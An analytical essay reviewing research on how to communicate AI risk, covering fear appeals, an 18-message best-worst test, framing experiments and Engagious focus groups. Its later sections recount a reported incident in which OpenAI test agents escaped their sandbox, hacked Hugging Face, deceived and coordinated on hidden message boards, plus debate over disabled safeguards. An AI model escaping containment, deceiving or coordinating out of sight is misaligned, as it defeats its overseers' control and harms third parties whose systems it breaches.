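Research on vaccination has a similar gap. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, reports that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found no difference in tetanus vaccination between people who saw a flipchart with a fear appeal and people who saw one without.

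Safe driving is a habit, however, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear worked better for actions people take once (0.43) than for actions they must repeat (0.21). Signing a petition about AI is a one-off action, so it may be easier to encourage through fear than slower driving is.

### Sharing a warning and working for a cause

Climate change resembles AI risk more than smoking or driving does, because one person's choices hardly affect the outcome. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share a post about cutting food emissions, and effort on a dull task. In the task, participants searched for particular combinations of numbers, and each page they completed, up to eight, paid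 for a real tree.

No message did best on every measure. Making climate change feel closer raised belief most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support most, by 2.6 points. Inducing negative emotions increased sharing most, by 12.1% compared with a control group that had read a literary passage. None of the 11 messages increased the number of trees, and several, including the negative-emotion message, appeared to reduce it.

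The study is best known for finding that a frightening message made people readier to share information but less ready to do tedious work. The finding about sharing is solid, though sharing here meant agreeing to post about eating less meat and dairy. The finding about tedious work is less certain. The messages that seemed to reduce tree planting also took the longest to get through, and people who have spent several extra minutes on a survey have less patience for a tedious task at the end. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time spent, some reductions remained, while five of the other messages now appeared to increase planting. The reductions may have occurred because negative emotion discourages effort, or because participants just wanted to finish.

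The effects also differed between audiences. According to *Psychology study unearths ways (2024)*, a press release from New York University, the negative messaging reduced policy support among people sceptical of climate change. A frightening article on AI could similarly persuade readers who already half believed it and put off those who did not, and an average over all readers would hide that difference.

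Stronger beliefs do not always come with greater effort, even in comparisons that don't test a message. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) compared liberals and conservatives among 51,224 participants in 60 countries. Liberals believed in climate change more strongly than conservatives, by 0.35 standard deviations, and supported climate policies more, by 0.27, but they did not plant significantly more trees.

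### Making a distant danger feel close

One reader of Johanna's post commented that a superintelligent AI is much scarier than a snake in theory, but only the snake would make him act at once. Psychologists use the term "psychological distance" for the feeling that a danger is remote. An event can seem remote because it is far away in time or space, would happen to strangers, or may never happen. If distance keeps people from acting, a message that shows how the danger could affect their own lives should help. Two studies from 2026 used AI systems to help create such messages, though neither was about risks from AI.

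Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, recruited American parents of children aged 15 or under. Each parent read about two versions of the year 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had done little. Some parents read a factual report, some read an AI-written letter from an unnamed person living in 2050, and some read an AI-written letter as if from their own child, written using the child's name, age, gender and location.

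Compared with the report, the stranger's letter raised empathy with people living in 2050 by 0.63 points and the child's letter raised it by 0.54. Neither letter detectably changed support for a package of climate policies. The estimated effects were −0.01 and −0.05 on a seven-point scale, and the confidence intervals exclude a rise of more than about a fifth of a point. Parents could also donate a 50-cent bonus to a reforestation charity, and the letters raised the share who did so by an estimated three or four percentage points, which was not significant. A letter from the parent's own child worked no better than one from a stranger.

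The letters' effects on support for the policies may have cancelled out. Parents who felt more empathy supported the policies more. But the letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's, and parents who thought it unlikely supported the policies less. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is more a hypothesis for further research than a finding. If it is right, a vivid story can make people care more about an outcome while giving them less hope of reaching it.

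The experiment has two limitations. The comparison group read a report on the same two futures, so the letters may have persuaded people as much as the report did. The researchers also analysed only those who had opened both scenarios, which left 659 people in the report group but 515 and 480 in the letter groups. If the groups began at roughly equal size, about four in five people got through the report but only about three in five through the letters. The parents who remained in the three groups may no longer have been comparable.

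In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a person spends six or seven minutes writing a story about their own life under some future policy failure, while an AI model suggests how to continue. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the story began with a 14-month wait to see a specialist, caused by cuts to medical training grants. In the second, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites. In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert-written story related to the same policy issue, and another used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

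The table gives the effects of writing the personal story, in standard deviations.

| Experiment and outcome | Compared with reading the expert story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: how close the issue felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security: how close the issue felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security: policy attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

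The issue came to feel closer by almost the same amount in both experiments, but attitudes shifted several times as much on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites. In the first experiment, attitudes shifted among people who knew little about the subject and hardly at all among the rest. But the researchers did not vary how settled people's opinions were, and they measured attitudes with two questions in the first experiment and seven in the second. They measured everything straight after the writing, so the effects may fade.

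Their explanation would also fit the letters, which did not change policy support. Climate change is a familiar and politically divisive subject, more like science funding than satellite security. If the explanation applies to AI, personal stories would work best with people who have not yet formed a view, or when the stories cover aspects of the risk that readers have not yet heard about.

Many participants found the 14-month wait an effective detail, but many others rejected it as unrealistic. The most common complaint in the satellite experiment was implausibility, and one person called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Johanna's fearful article also had a credibility problem. Details make a danger easier to picture, but each one also gives a sceptical reader something to dispute.

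Some people also became so preoccupied with their own predicament that they stopped thinking about the policy. About 13% of the complaints in the science experiment were about this. In the satellite experiment, about 17% of the complaints were about stories that described the disruption without explaining how the attack caused it or how better security policy could have prevented it.

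## Jobs, children or extinction: a comparison of eighteen messages

Most of the experiments described so far gave each participant one text and compared the groups afterwards. Campaigners often face a narrower decision, which is which of several harms to mention in a leaflet or advert that has room for one sentence. Trippenbach and colleagues tested that choice and concluded that the sentence should be about jobs or children, and that extinction is the worst subject.

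On 20 and 21 October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They posted the paper on 9 November and revised it three days later. Trippenbach and colleagues note in a summary that the study was a joint project of the think tank Centre for Future Generations, the campaign agency Blue State and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI.

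### How best-worst scaling produces a score

The study used best-worst scaling, which survey firms often call MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

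Each person answered fifteen questions with four messages each, so each message came up about 3.3 times per person and about 3,500 times in the whole survey. Someone who sees A, B, C and D and picks A as most compelling and D as least has ranked five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C. But 18 messages form 153 pairs, and each person saw an average pair together only 0.6 times, so a reliable ranking depends on pooling many people's answers.

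The simplest score takes the number of times people picked a message as most compelling, subtracts the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and divides by the number of times it was shown. In this invented example, 100 people each see the same four messages once.

| Message about | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 15 | +0.30 |
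| Children | 35 | 15 | +0.20 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −0.10 |
| Extinction | 5 | 45 | −0.40 |

The scores always add up to zero because each question produces one winner and one loser. Even if all four messages had moved people to protest, respondents would still have had to pick one as the least compelling. The same table could also come from 100 people who found all four dull. A score of zero for a single message is ambiguous too, since people may never have picked it as most or least compelling, or may have picked it equally often as each.

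Forcing people to choose prevents them from rating everything highly, as they could in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. It is also closer to how people make political decisions, although here they chose between sentences rather than issues.

### Jobs and children came first

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and messages about children also scored very well. The three messages about children had the most similar scores, so their exact wording seemed to matter little. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last overall.

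The order varied somewhat between groups.

| Group | What stood out |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | Existential risk came fourth of six |
| Aged 25–34 | Receptive to messages on inequality |
| Aged 35–44 | More attentive to mental health |
| Aged 65 and over, with adult children | Strongest response to children and jobs |
| Women | Stronger response than men to messages on children |
| People who are not parents | Children came second |
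| Trump voters and the oldest people | Most responsive to weapons of mass destruction |

Trippenbach and colleagues' breakdown shows that existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although they call it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" in their abstract. The youngest adults ranked two other themes below it, but that result is uncertain because a sample of this size would normally include only about 120 people aged 18 to 24.

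The messages also differed in tactic. Some stated a risk, while others appealed to consensus, pointed to what other people think or told a story. Theme made more difference than tactic, and on jobs and children the messages that stated a risk did best. But there were only three messages per theme, so the result for each pairing of theme and tactic depends on very few sentences.

One message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled down the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. Only three sentences represented existential risk, and three others might have scored differently. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a few of the possible messages.

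They take the result as evidence against vivid but detached storytelling. That seems too strong to me, because 14 words are too few to produce the kind of absorption Green and Brock studied.

Vividness is more likely to affect readers in longer material. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an experiment that compared AI risk stories about an identifiable victim with ones about a group of victims. Differences in vividness accounted for the whole effect of the type of victim on readers' concern. The post is inconsistent about which type was more vivid, so it is better evidence for making stories vivid than for any advice on whom to write about.

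The ranking also depends on which themes were tested. Jobs beat five others, but a theme that wasn't tested might have done better. Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological research and tools for reasoning, asked people about 16 concerns. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried them substantially more than the other 13, and none of the three was a theme in the message test.

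### From a ranking to a claim about action

The test by Trippenbach and colleagues can't establish their claim that abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action from the general public". It had no control group, did not measure opinions before and after, and gave nobody the chance to sign anything. A message can come last of 18 and still persuade people. Johanna's fearful article raised perceived risk and support for a pause, and a best-worst test would have missed both effects.

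People can also change their minds about extinction when they hear more than a sentence about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of the audience at a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard University. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their views most. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. But people who attend such a talk are unusual, as their starting estimate of 50% suggests, and there was no comparison group.

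Best-worst scores also favour broad appeal over strong appeal to a few people. Suppose one person in 20 finds an extinction message so alarming that they would give up their weekends to campaign, while most of the others pick it as the least compelling. It would score far below a mildly agreeable message about jobs, even if the jobs message recruited nobody. The score is a sensible guide for a politician who needs a majority, but a protest group may care more about the one in 20.

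The jobs theme ranked highest for prompting action, but the strongest reason for doubt comes from the researchers' own focus groups. Although participants cared deeply about jobs, they rarely connected the threat to their own work with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

That could change if a message made the government's role clear. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 79% of Americans worry that the government has no plan for managing the displacement of entire industries. A person can feel this way and still see retraining as their own responsibility, but a campaigner could appeal to that worry. In Witte's terms, perceived efficacy is missing, since a worker may know how to take a course but not what to ask a legislator for.

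A British trial came closer to measuring action by testing how willing 3,467 adults were to act on different AI harms after reading about them. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a technology founder, describes the preregistered, randomised trial, which the Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, jobs scored 58, harms to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The scores are relative, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act.

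The trial supports the low ranking of extinction with a different method and in a different country, so three badly written sentences are a less likely explanation for that ranking. It gives less support to the high ranking of jobs. The environment came first in the trial but was not among the six themes tested in the United States. More than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so at least some were ready to act, but the signatures would need to be broken down by harm to show which subject persuaded people to sign.

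### What the FrameWorks Institute tested

The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, ran three online experiments with 7,867 American adults for *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Some participants read a short message, which stayed on the screen for at least 30 seconds, and then answered questions about their understanding of AI and their support for policies to prevent it from causing harm. A control group, which the 18-message test lacked, answered the questions without reading a message. All the messages were about AI and bias, so the experiments can't show whether bias, jobs or extinction is the best subject.

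The institute instead tested different ways to explain one harm, bias in AI. It compared AI to an amplifier that turns up society's prejudices, to a credit score that reflects past discrimination in lending, and to a rigged game. In group discussions, it tried explaining how bias arises, for example when software uses old arrest records to direct patrols and so sends more officers to Black neighbourhoods that police already patrol too heavily. It also tried appeals to fairness, civil rights, justice and human rights.

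A pilot survey of 250 people tested five one-sentence definitions of AI. Afterwards, 21% said their understanding had changed, and on average people gave more accurate answers about what AI is. The two most effective definitions described AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data, and one also described it as lacking awareness or consciousness. Both made people less inclined to think of AI as sentient. But everyone read a definition and answered the same nine questions twice, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

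These definitions suit a warning about bias, because a machine that copies patterns will copy prejudice too. They may be a poor fit for a warning about extinction. People could lose control of an AI system that isn't conscious, but a reader who has just learned that AI is a process for finding patterns has less reason to imagine it resisting its operators. A campaign that explains everyday harms well could therefore make the risk of extinction harder to believe. The institute did not test this. It published its results in May 2026, but it began the experiments in July 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and finished them in March 2023.

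### Three explanations for the weakness of extinction messages

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers to engaging with extinction. They acknowledge that they borrowed all three from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence that the barriers operate in communication about AI.

The first barrier is avoidance of death. It draws on terror management theory, which holds that awareness of death can make people anxious, and that they control this anxiety by holding on to their culture's values and their self-esteem. In a 1994 experiment, American students who had written about their own death favoured the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one more strongly than other students did.

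Many Labs 4, a large replication project, could not reproduce that result. Its published analysis covered 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants, and the effect did not appear whether or not the original researchers had advised on the procedure. Defenders of the theory had criticised an earlier version of the analysis for including laboratories with too few participants. People plainly often avoid thinking about death, but the failed replication weakens the experimental basis for treating that avoidance as a known psychological mechanism.

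The barrier also poorly explains the results of the message test. Weapons of mass destruction kill many people, yet messages about them beat messages about inequality. When focus groups discussed children, participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues present Google search data in which interest in "AI suicide" rose far above interest in "AI extinction" when such deaths were in the news. People were evidently willing to think about death when they could name who or what was involved and picture the cause.

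The second barrier is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year grows 32-fold in five years, but someone who assumes the first year's increase will simply repeat expects it to grow only sixfold. Psychologists have found this error since the 1970s, and it could make rapid progress in AI seem implausible. But many warnings about jobs also depend on progress that hasn't happened yet. US unemployment was 4.2% when Trippenbach and colleagues wrote, and the jobs theme still came first. The bias might explain why people think extinction is far off, but it can't easily explain why jobs ranked above extinction.

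The third explanation is that readers have no personal reference point for extinction. Experiments since 1977 have shown that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. A reader can picture losing a job or finding a child in love with a chatbot, but nothing in daily life resembles the end of humanity. This is the most plausible of the three explanations, though findings about memory may not carry over to decisions such as signing a petition. The results also suggest that the reference point need not be personal. People without children ranked messages about children second, and people over 65, many of them presumably retired, were among those who responded most strongly to messages about jobs. Similarly, Powdthavee and colleagues found that a letter from a parent's own future child worked no better than one from a stranger.

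Familiarity fits these results better than self-interest does. Retired people have seen what unemployment does to a family, and people without children have met lonely teenagers. Readers may also find it easier to believe that familiar harms can be remedied. The technology founder who reported the British trial concludes that the harms most likely to mobilise people are "specific, local, fightable and immediate", and "fightable" is close to what Witte means by efficacy. Neither study tested familiarity or efficacy separately from the subject of the message.

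### The people most likely to act

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to choose an audience as well as a message, so they used a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries that the Seismic Foundation had published earlier in 2025. In it, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. Of all respondents, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

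Seismic sorted people into segments using 15 questions, each with a sliding scale between two opposing statements. Principal component analysis combined questions that people tended to answer in similar ways, and a Gaussian mixture model then grouped people with similar results into 20 segments. Seismic selected five segments that combined concern about AI or exposure to it at work with a greater readiness for civic action.

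Trippenbach and colleagues focus on two of the five groups. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, are educated, politically active and keen users of AI. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost everything in their job. "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million, are older, more affluent and socially progressive. They worry more about society and future generations than about their own jobs, and 60% of them think AI is underregulated.

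Seismic chose the segments partly for their record of civic action, so it makes sense that these people look easy to mobilise. The survey doesn't show that they would act on AI. The published results of the message test aren't broken down by segment, so they don't show whether World Guardians share the general preference for messages about jobs and children. World Guardians might be more open than most people to a warning about catastrophe, because they already worry about climate change and AI in warfare.

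In a press release for *On the Razor's Edge*, Seismic Foundation's report on the survey, founder Sander Volten said the data proved that AI was already a matter of public concern and was about to break into the mainstream. The first claim is reasonable, but one survey of how people feel now can't prove a forecast.

### From chatbot laws to catastrophic risk

Trippenbach and colleagues want to reduce catastrophic risk too. They want to start from harms that people already care about, use them to raise AI's salience, and so create "policy demand", their term for pressure on politicians from many groups at once. They compare this to how air quality, biodiversity and energy security became a single cause, the environment, though they call the comparison a heuristic rather than a prediction.

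The main example is suicides linked to chatbots. Public anger about these deaths could lead to mandatory safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability, transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. Institutions created to carry out these measures could later deal with larger dangers.

Some of these measures would carry over better than others. A whistleblower law protects an engineer who reports a hidden danger, whether it threatens one teenager or everyone. Safety tests carry over less well, because testing how a chatbot responds to a suicidal user doesn't show whether it would help build a biological weapon. Rules that apply only at release would also not cover a dangerous system that a company uses internally. Liability is a weak protection against extinction, because a company can be made to pay damages only if it survives the harm.

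The technology founder offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old, died after seeing harmful material on social media, and her father's campaign helped shift discussion from harmful content to how companies design their platforms. The resulting law covers far more than the original harm, and the government extended it to AI chatbots after people used Grok to make intimate images of others. This is good evidence that a law's scope can expand, but this one has expanded mostly to other kinds of harmful online content. A regulator would need different powers and expertise to deal with loss of control of AI.

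Worry about one AI harm might carry over to others more easily than support for a law does. Clearer Thinking found that a single general factor accounted for about half of the variation in people's answers about 16 AI concerns, so people who worry about one harm tend to worry about the others. This doesn't show that making someone more worried about jobs will make them more worried about extinction, because a generally anxious person would score high on both with or without a campaign.

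Trippenbach and colleagues accept the main objection, that politicians may pass only narrow measures. They say age limits on chatbots, parental controls and content warnings could calm the public without building any wider capacity to govern AI. The campaign might also provoke industry into dismissing the whole subject as a moral panic. They answer that communicators must deliberately present each harm as evidence that AI needs broader governance. They argue that everyday concerns are not enough on their own but are still necessary, because politicians will not take on powerful interests over an issue that voters rank low. The message test doesn't show that everyday concerns are necessary, and governments have sometimes acted on dangers that few voters were thinking about.

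Another objection is that the approach may seem evasive. Someone who joins a campaign about children and later learns that its organisers were mainly worried about extinction may feel used, and opponents would quickly point out the difference. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay that argues for stating the extinction risk plainly, describes how politicians interpreted a softened case for an AI bill as an attempt by established companies to keep out competitors. The remarks it cites, from Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, show that people may assume a worse motive when campaigners leave out their main one. But the remarks are about AI regulation in general, so they don't show that a blunter message would have been better received.

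The technology founder would warn legislators about extinction and the public about everyday harms. The founder notes that ControlAI, a campaign group, persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures by talking about catastrophe. But legislators and voters read the same newspapers, so the two messages have to be compatible. One way to achieve this is to put both in the same story. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that a sequence from current problems to future catastrophe appealed to both conservatives and liberals.

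## The order of the story and the use of a real incident: focus groups in summer 2026

A speaker with several minutes to warn about AI can mention many harms and has to decide on their order. On 28 and 29 July 2026, Engagious, a consultancy that tests and rewrites messages for businesses and advocacy groups, tested a warning about AI on focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It then rewrote the warning and tested the new version on 13 and 20 August. It advises speakers to begin with problems people already have, describe a real incident in which AI systems got out of control, go on to possible catastrophes, and finish with specific laws.

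It is unclear who paid for the tests. Engagious describes its business in its *Swing Voter Project* as refining messages for clients, but it names no client in its summary of the AI findings. It calls the script in favour of AI the "opposition" script, so the client was probably someone who wants AI regulated. Such work aims to make one side's message as persuasive as possible rather than to find out whether warnings persuade.

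### How a dial test works

Engagious' *A Peek at the Fun Part of Message Refinement* describes the usual procedure. Participants first use a dial to answer questions about themselves and their views on the issue. They then watch a video, usually a debate in which one actress presents the client's message and another presents the best arguments against it. As they watch, they turn the dial between 0 and 100 to show how much they agree at that moment.

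Afterwards, participants say which speaker they sided with and may answer some of the opening questions again. The moderator replays the clips where agreement jumped or fell and asks why. Engagious then edits the script and usually runs another round. It has run its dial tests online since 2020, so people from different regions can join the same group.

The dials have an advantage over ordinary discussion because people record their reactions to the video before they discuss it, so a confident talker has less chance to sway them. But a high reading shows that someone agrees with a sentence, not that it changed their mind. A parent who already worries about chatbots will turn the dial up at a line about children without having learned anything.

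A dial reading also depends on what people have just heard. A line about extinction might do badly as an opening and much better after five minutes on jobs and children. Dial tests could therefore be a good way to compare orders, but Engagious reports testing only one. Before the research, it had guessed that a warning should start with present concerns, use the credibility gained to introduce catastrophe, and then turn to regulation. The tests suggest that this order works well enough, but they can't show that it works better than starting with catastrophe.

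### The four-part story

The first two columns of the table summarise the story that Engagious recommends. The third applies the idea of narrative coherence to it.

| Stage | What the script covers | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Present problems | Jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation, privacy | Listeners find themselves agreeing, which gives them a reason to trust the speaker on less familiar claims |
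| Emerging problems | An OpenAI model that escaped its "sandbox" (a closed test environment), hacked others and engaged in deception | AI has already done something its makers did not intend, so a larger loss of control seems possible |
| Future problems | People causing catastrophes with AI, people using AI to control others, AI threatening humans by itself | The danger is too big for individuals to handle, so there is a reason for government to act |
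| Government measures | Tests by the Department of Energy, reporting of incidents, a "kill switch", stronger export controls on AI chips, state laws if Congress does nothing, more say for citizens over data centres | Listeners have something specific to support |

The present problems help only if listeners recognise them. The July script included the claim that AI was making people dumber. This did poorly because participants who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber, though they did worry about its effects on children's education and development. In August Engagious replaced the line with "AI is dehumanizing", which scored much better, slightly more so among liberals.

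Data centres are a promising place to start because many people are already fighting them. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, more than 800 community groups in 49 US states are organising against data centre projects, and their number more than doubled in the first three months of 2026. In Doña Ana County, a first-time candidate ran for local office to oppose a $165 billion project. People in such places have a grievance and a decision they can influence, which most warnings about AI can't offer.

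The real incident connects everyday complaints to catastrophe. Without it, the story goes straight from a lost job to the end of humanity, and listeners have to imagine the steps between. Because the incident involved AI acting outside its instructions, it supports the claim that AI could be a threat by itself. It is weaker evidence that a dictator or terrorist would use AI successfully, although it shows that AI systems can hack.

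The ending fits the beginning less well. Incident reports and a kill switch address the danger of losing control, and local decisions address complaints about data centres. But none of the six measures deals directly with jobs, children's use of AI, privacy or dehumanisation, unless a state passes a law on them. Someone won over by the opening lines about jobs finds no remedy for unemployment at the end. A campaign that used this story could fix that by adding a measure on jobs or children.

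### From company leaders to Hugging Face

In July, the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the AI companies xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not, and the whole argument sounded like conjecture to participants. For August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with the story of Hugging Face.

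The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* outlines what happened. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that take a series of actions with little human help. The agents found a way out of their test environment and onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while looking for information that would help them complete or get around the tests.

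Engagious says that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that warnings about future risks no longer seemed like fearmongering. Many participants were horrified, and most had never heard of the incident.

Engagious also says that the full extent of the incident came to light between the two rounds, but the dates don't quite support this. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (Klonick, 2026) says OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July, a week before the first groups met. The fuller account came only in late August, after the last group. OpenAI and outside investigators then revealed that some 1,200 agents had been involved and had planned the attack on secret message boards, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. The August groups were therefore reacting to a milder version of the story.

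It is hard to tell whether the incident caused the improvement, because Engagious changed several things at once. It removed three messengers whom conservatives found unconvincing, added the incident, replaced the line about people getting dumber, and admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. Conservatives might have warmed to the script even if Engagious had only removed the company leaders.

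The groups were also small, and Engagious reports neither their size nor any scores. Even if each round had 40 people, which would be generous for four focus groups, comparing the two rounds would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.6 standard deviations. That is roughly twice the average effect that pooled studies find for stories. An effect that large is possible, but nobody else can check it without the scores.

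Still, participants' strong reaction to the incident supports Engagious' explanation, since they would have had less reason to react that way if some other edit had made the difference. Most of them hadn't heard of the incident, so news coverage between the rounds is unlikely to explain the gain. The incident probably helped, but the tests don't show how much, or how much of the gain came from dropping the leaders. An experiment could separate the two effects by randomly assigning several hundred conservatives to a script with the leaders, the incident, both or neither.

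A later poll suggests that many conservatives are open to the idea that AI could cause human extinction. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio by Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, a group that campaigns for strong AI rules. In each state, between 54% and 60% of Republicans agreed that AI could eventually pose a risk to human survival. The statement is easy to agree with, and the figures don't show whether the summer's events changed anyone's mind. But the results make it more likely that the July script failed with conservatives partly because of whom it quoted.

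Knowing that something similar has really happened may also matter more for a warning about AI than it did for Green and Brock's murder story. Readers were about equally absorbed in that story whether it was labelled fact or fiction.

### Support for the measures without fear of catastrophe

The August script may have made catastrophe seem more plausible without changing what people wanted government to do. In the July round, participants supported the six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. A campaign for only those six measures might not need to convince anyone that AI could kill everyone.

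This evidence is useful but rather weak. With so few people, a modest link between fear and support would not have shown up. Participants had also just listened to a warning about AI, and the measures sound easy to adopt. Most people would agree to a kill switch if nobody mentions its drawbacks or whether it would work.

Belief in catastrophe may matter more for winning support for drastic policies. In Johanna's experiment, the fearful article stood out on support for a pause but not on support for a regulator. None of the six measures that Engagious tested would stop companies from building more powerful systems. People may accept safety tests because they dislike the companies or worry about their children, but they may want a stronger reason to halt development.

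Conservatives accepted regulation "grudgingly", and the wording of the proposal mattered to them. They distrusted bureaucracy and disliked the idea of "more regulation", but were more receptive to specific measures. Some conservative men also worried that rules would bind the United States but not China. Liberals liked the measures too, but some expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

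In Witte's terms, both sides had doubts about efficacy, for different reasons. A script might reassure both by explaining who would carry out a safety test and what would happen to a company that failed it. Engagious does not report testing such an explanation.

### When people dispute the incident

Using a real incident probably gave the warning an advantage in August, because whether an incident happened is a matter of fact, while company leaders can exaggerate. But people can accept that an event happened and still disagree about what it means. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* compares the incident to a Rorschach test, in which people see different things in the same inkblots.

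In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom calls the attack on Hugging Face the clearest warning shot so far that AI may become catastrophically dangerous. Others suspect it was an advertisement. One person told the newsletter Platformer that it was "basically a marketing pitch". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* rejects that theory as ridiculous, since OpenAI lost control of its models, failed to notice for several days and ended up with law enforcement involved. An expert quoted in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face* accepts the findings but wants readers to separate the technical evidence from the marketing.

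The suspicion is understandable because much of the story came from OpenAI. Engagious took Altman's name out of the script, but listeners who look up the incident will find his company calling it a warning shot. OpenAI isn't the only source, however. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* notes that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion the week before OpenAI took responsibility. A script could rely more on Hugging Face and the outside investigators.

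A more serious challenge is the argument that people were to blame for the incident. Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026) made this argument to conservative readers on 18 September, four weeks after the last focus group. Drawing on an analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Townhall wrote that OpenAI had deliberately disabled safeguards, and that its engineers saw a model exploiting a weakness and let it continue. The 1,200 agents were one model run 1,200 times. Townhall concluded that AI remains a tool, and accused politicians of using a dramatic story to expand government authority.

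This argument weakens some parts of the four-part story more than others. If engineers switched off the safeguards, the incident is weaker evidence that AI will escape people who are trying hard to contain it. But it is at least as good a reason for outside tests and compulsory incident reports, which exist to catch careless companies. A script could say that OpenAI made reckless decisions and that its agents then did things nobody had asked for. That version would be less frightening but harder to debunk.

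None of the August participants could have read Townhall's article, and most were hearing about the incident for the first time, so they were easier to persuade. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, describes how commentators first treated the incident as proof that could end the debate with sceptics, before reporting showed that OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents. People who have heard both versions may react less strongly than the August groups did, and Engagious would need to test the script again to find out.

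### Science fiction as help and hindrance

In August Engagious acknowledged the "science fiction" and "Hollywood" side of AI risk in its script, though many campaigners avoid mentioning films about killer robots. Participants then brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible*, *I, Robot*, *Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks the films gave them a familiar reference point. Journalists made the same comparison unprompted. Newport says in *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue* that in the first days of coverage the Associated Press joked that James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, had warned us.

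Films could help because people have no personal experience of extinction to draw on, but almost everyone knows a story in which a machine stops obeying. Mentioning films also deals with an objection before listeners raise it. But the script had mentioned science fiction, so it isn't surprising that participants named examples. Those examples show that participants understood the comparison, but not that it persuaded them.

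Researchers who study stories about AI are more worried. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in summer 2020. The scholars thought the best-known stories present AI either as a threat or as a cure for everything, and that both distract people from what the technology can do and how it affects daily life. They wanted more stories about ordinary uses, such as care for the elderly, and about problems such as bias. Chubb and colleagues point out that they studied experts' beliefs about these stories, and they did not test how audiences react.

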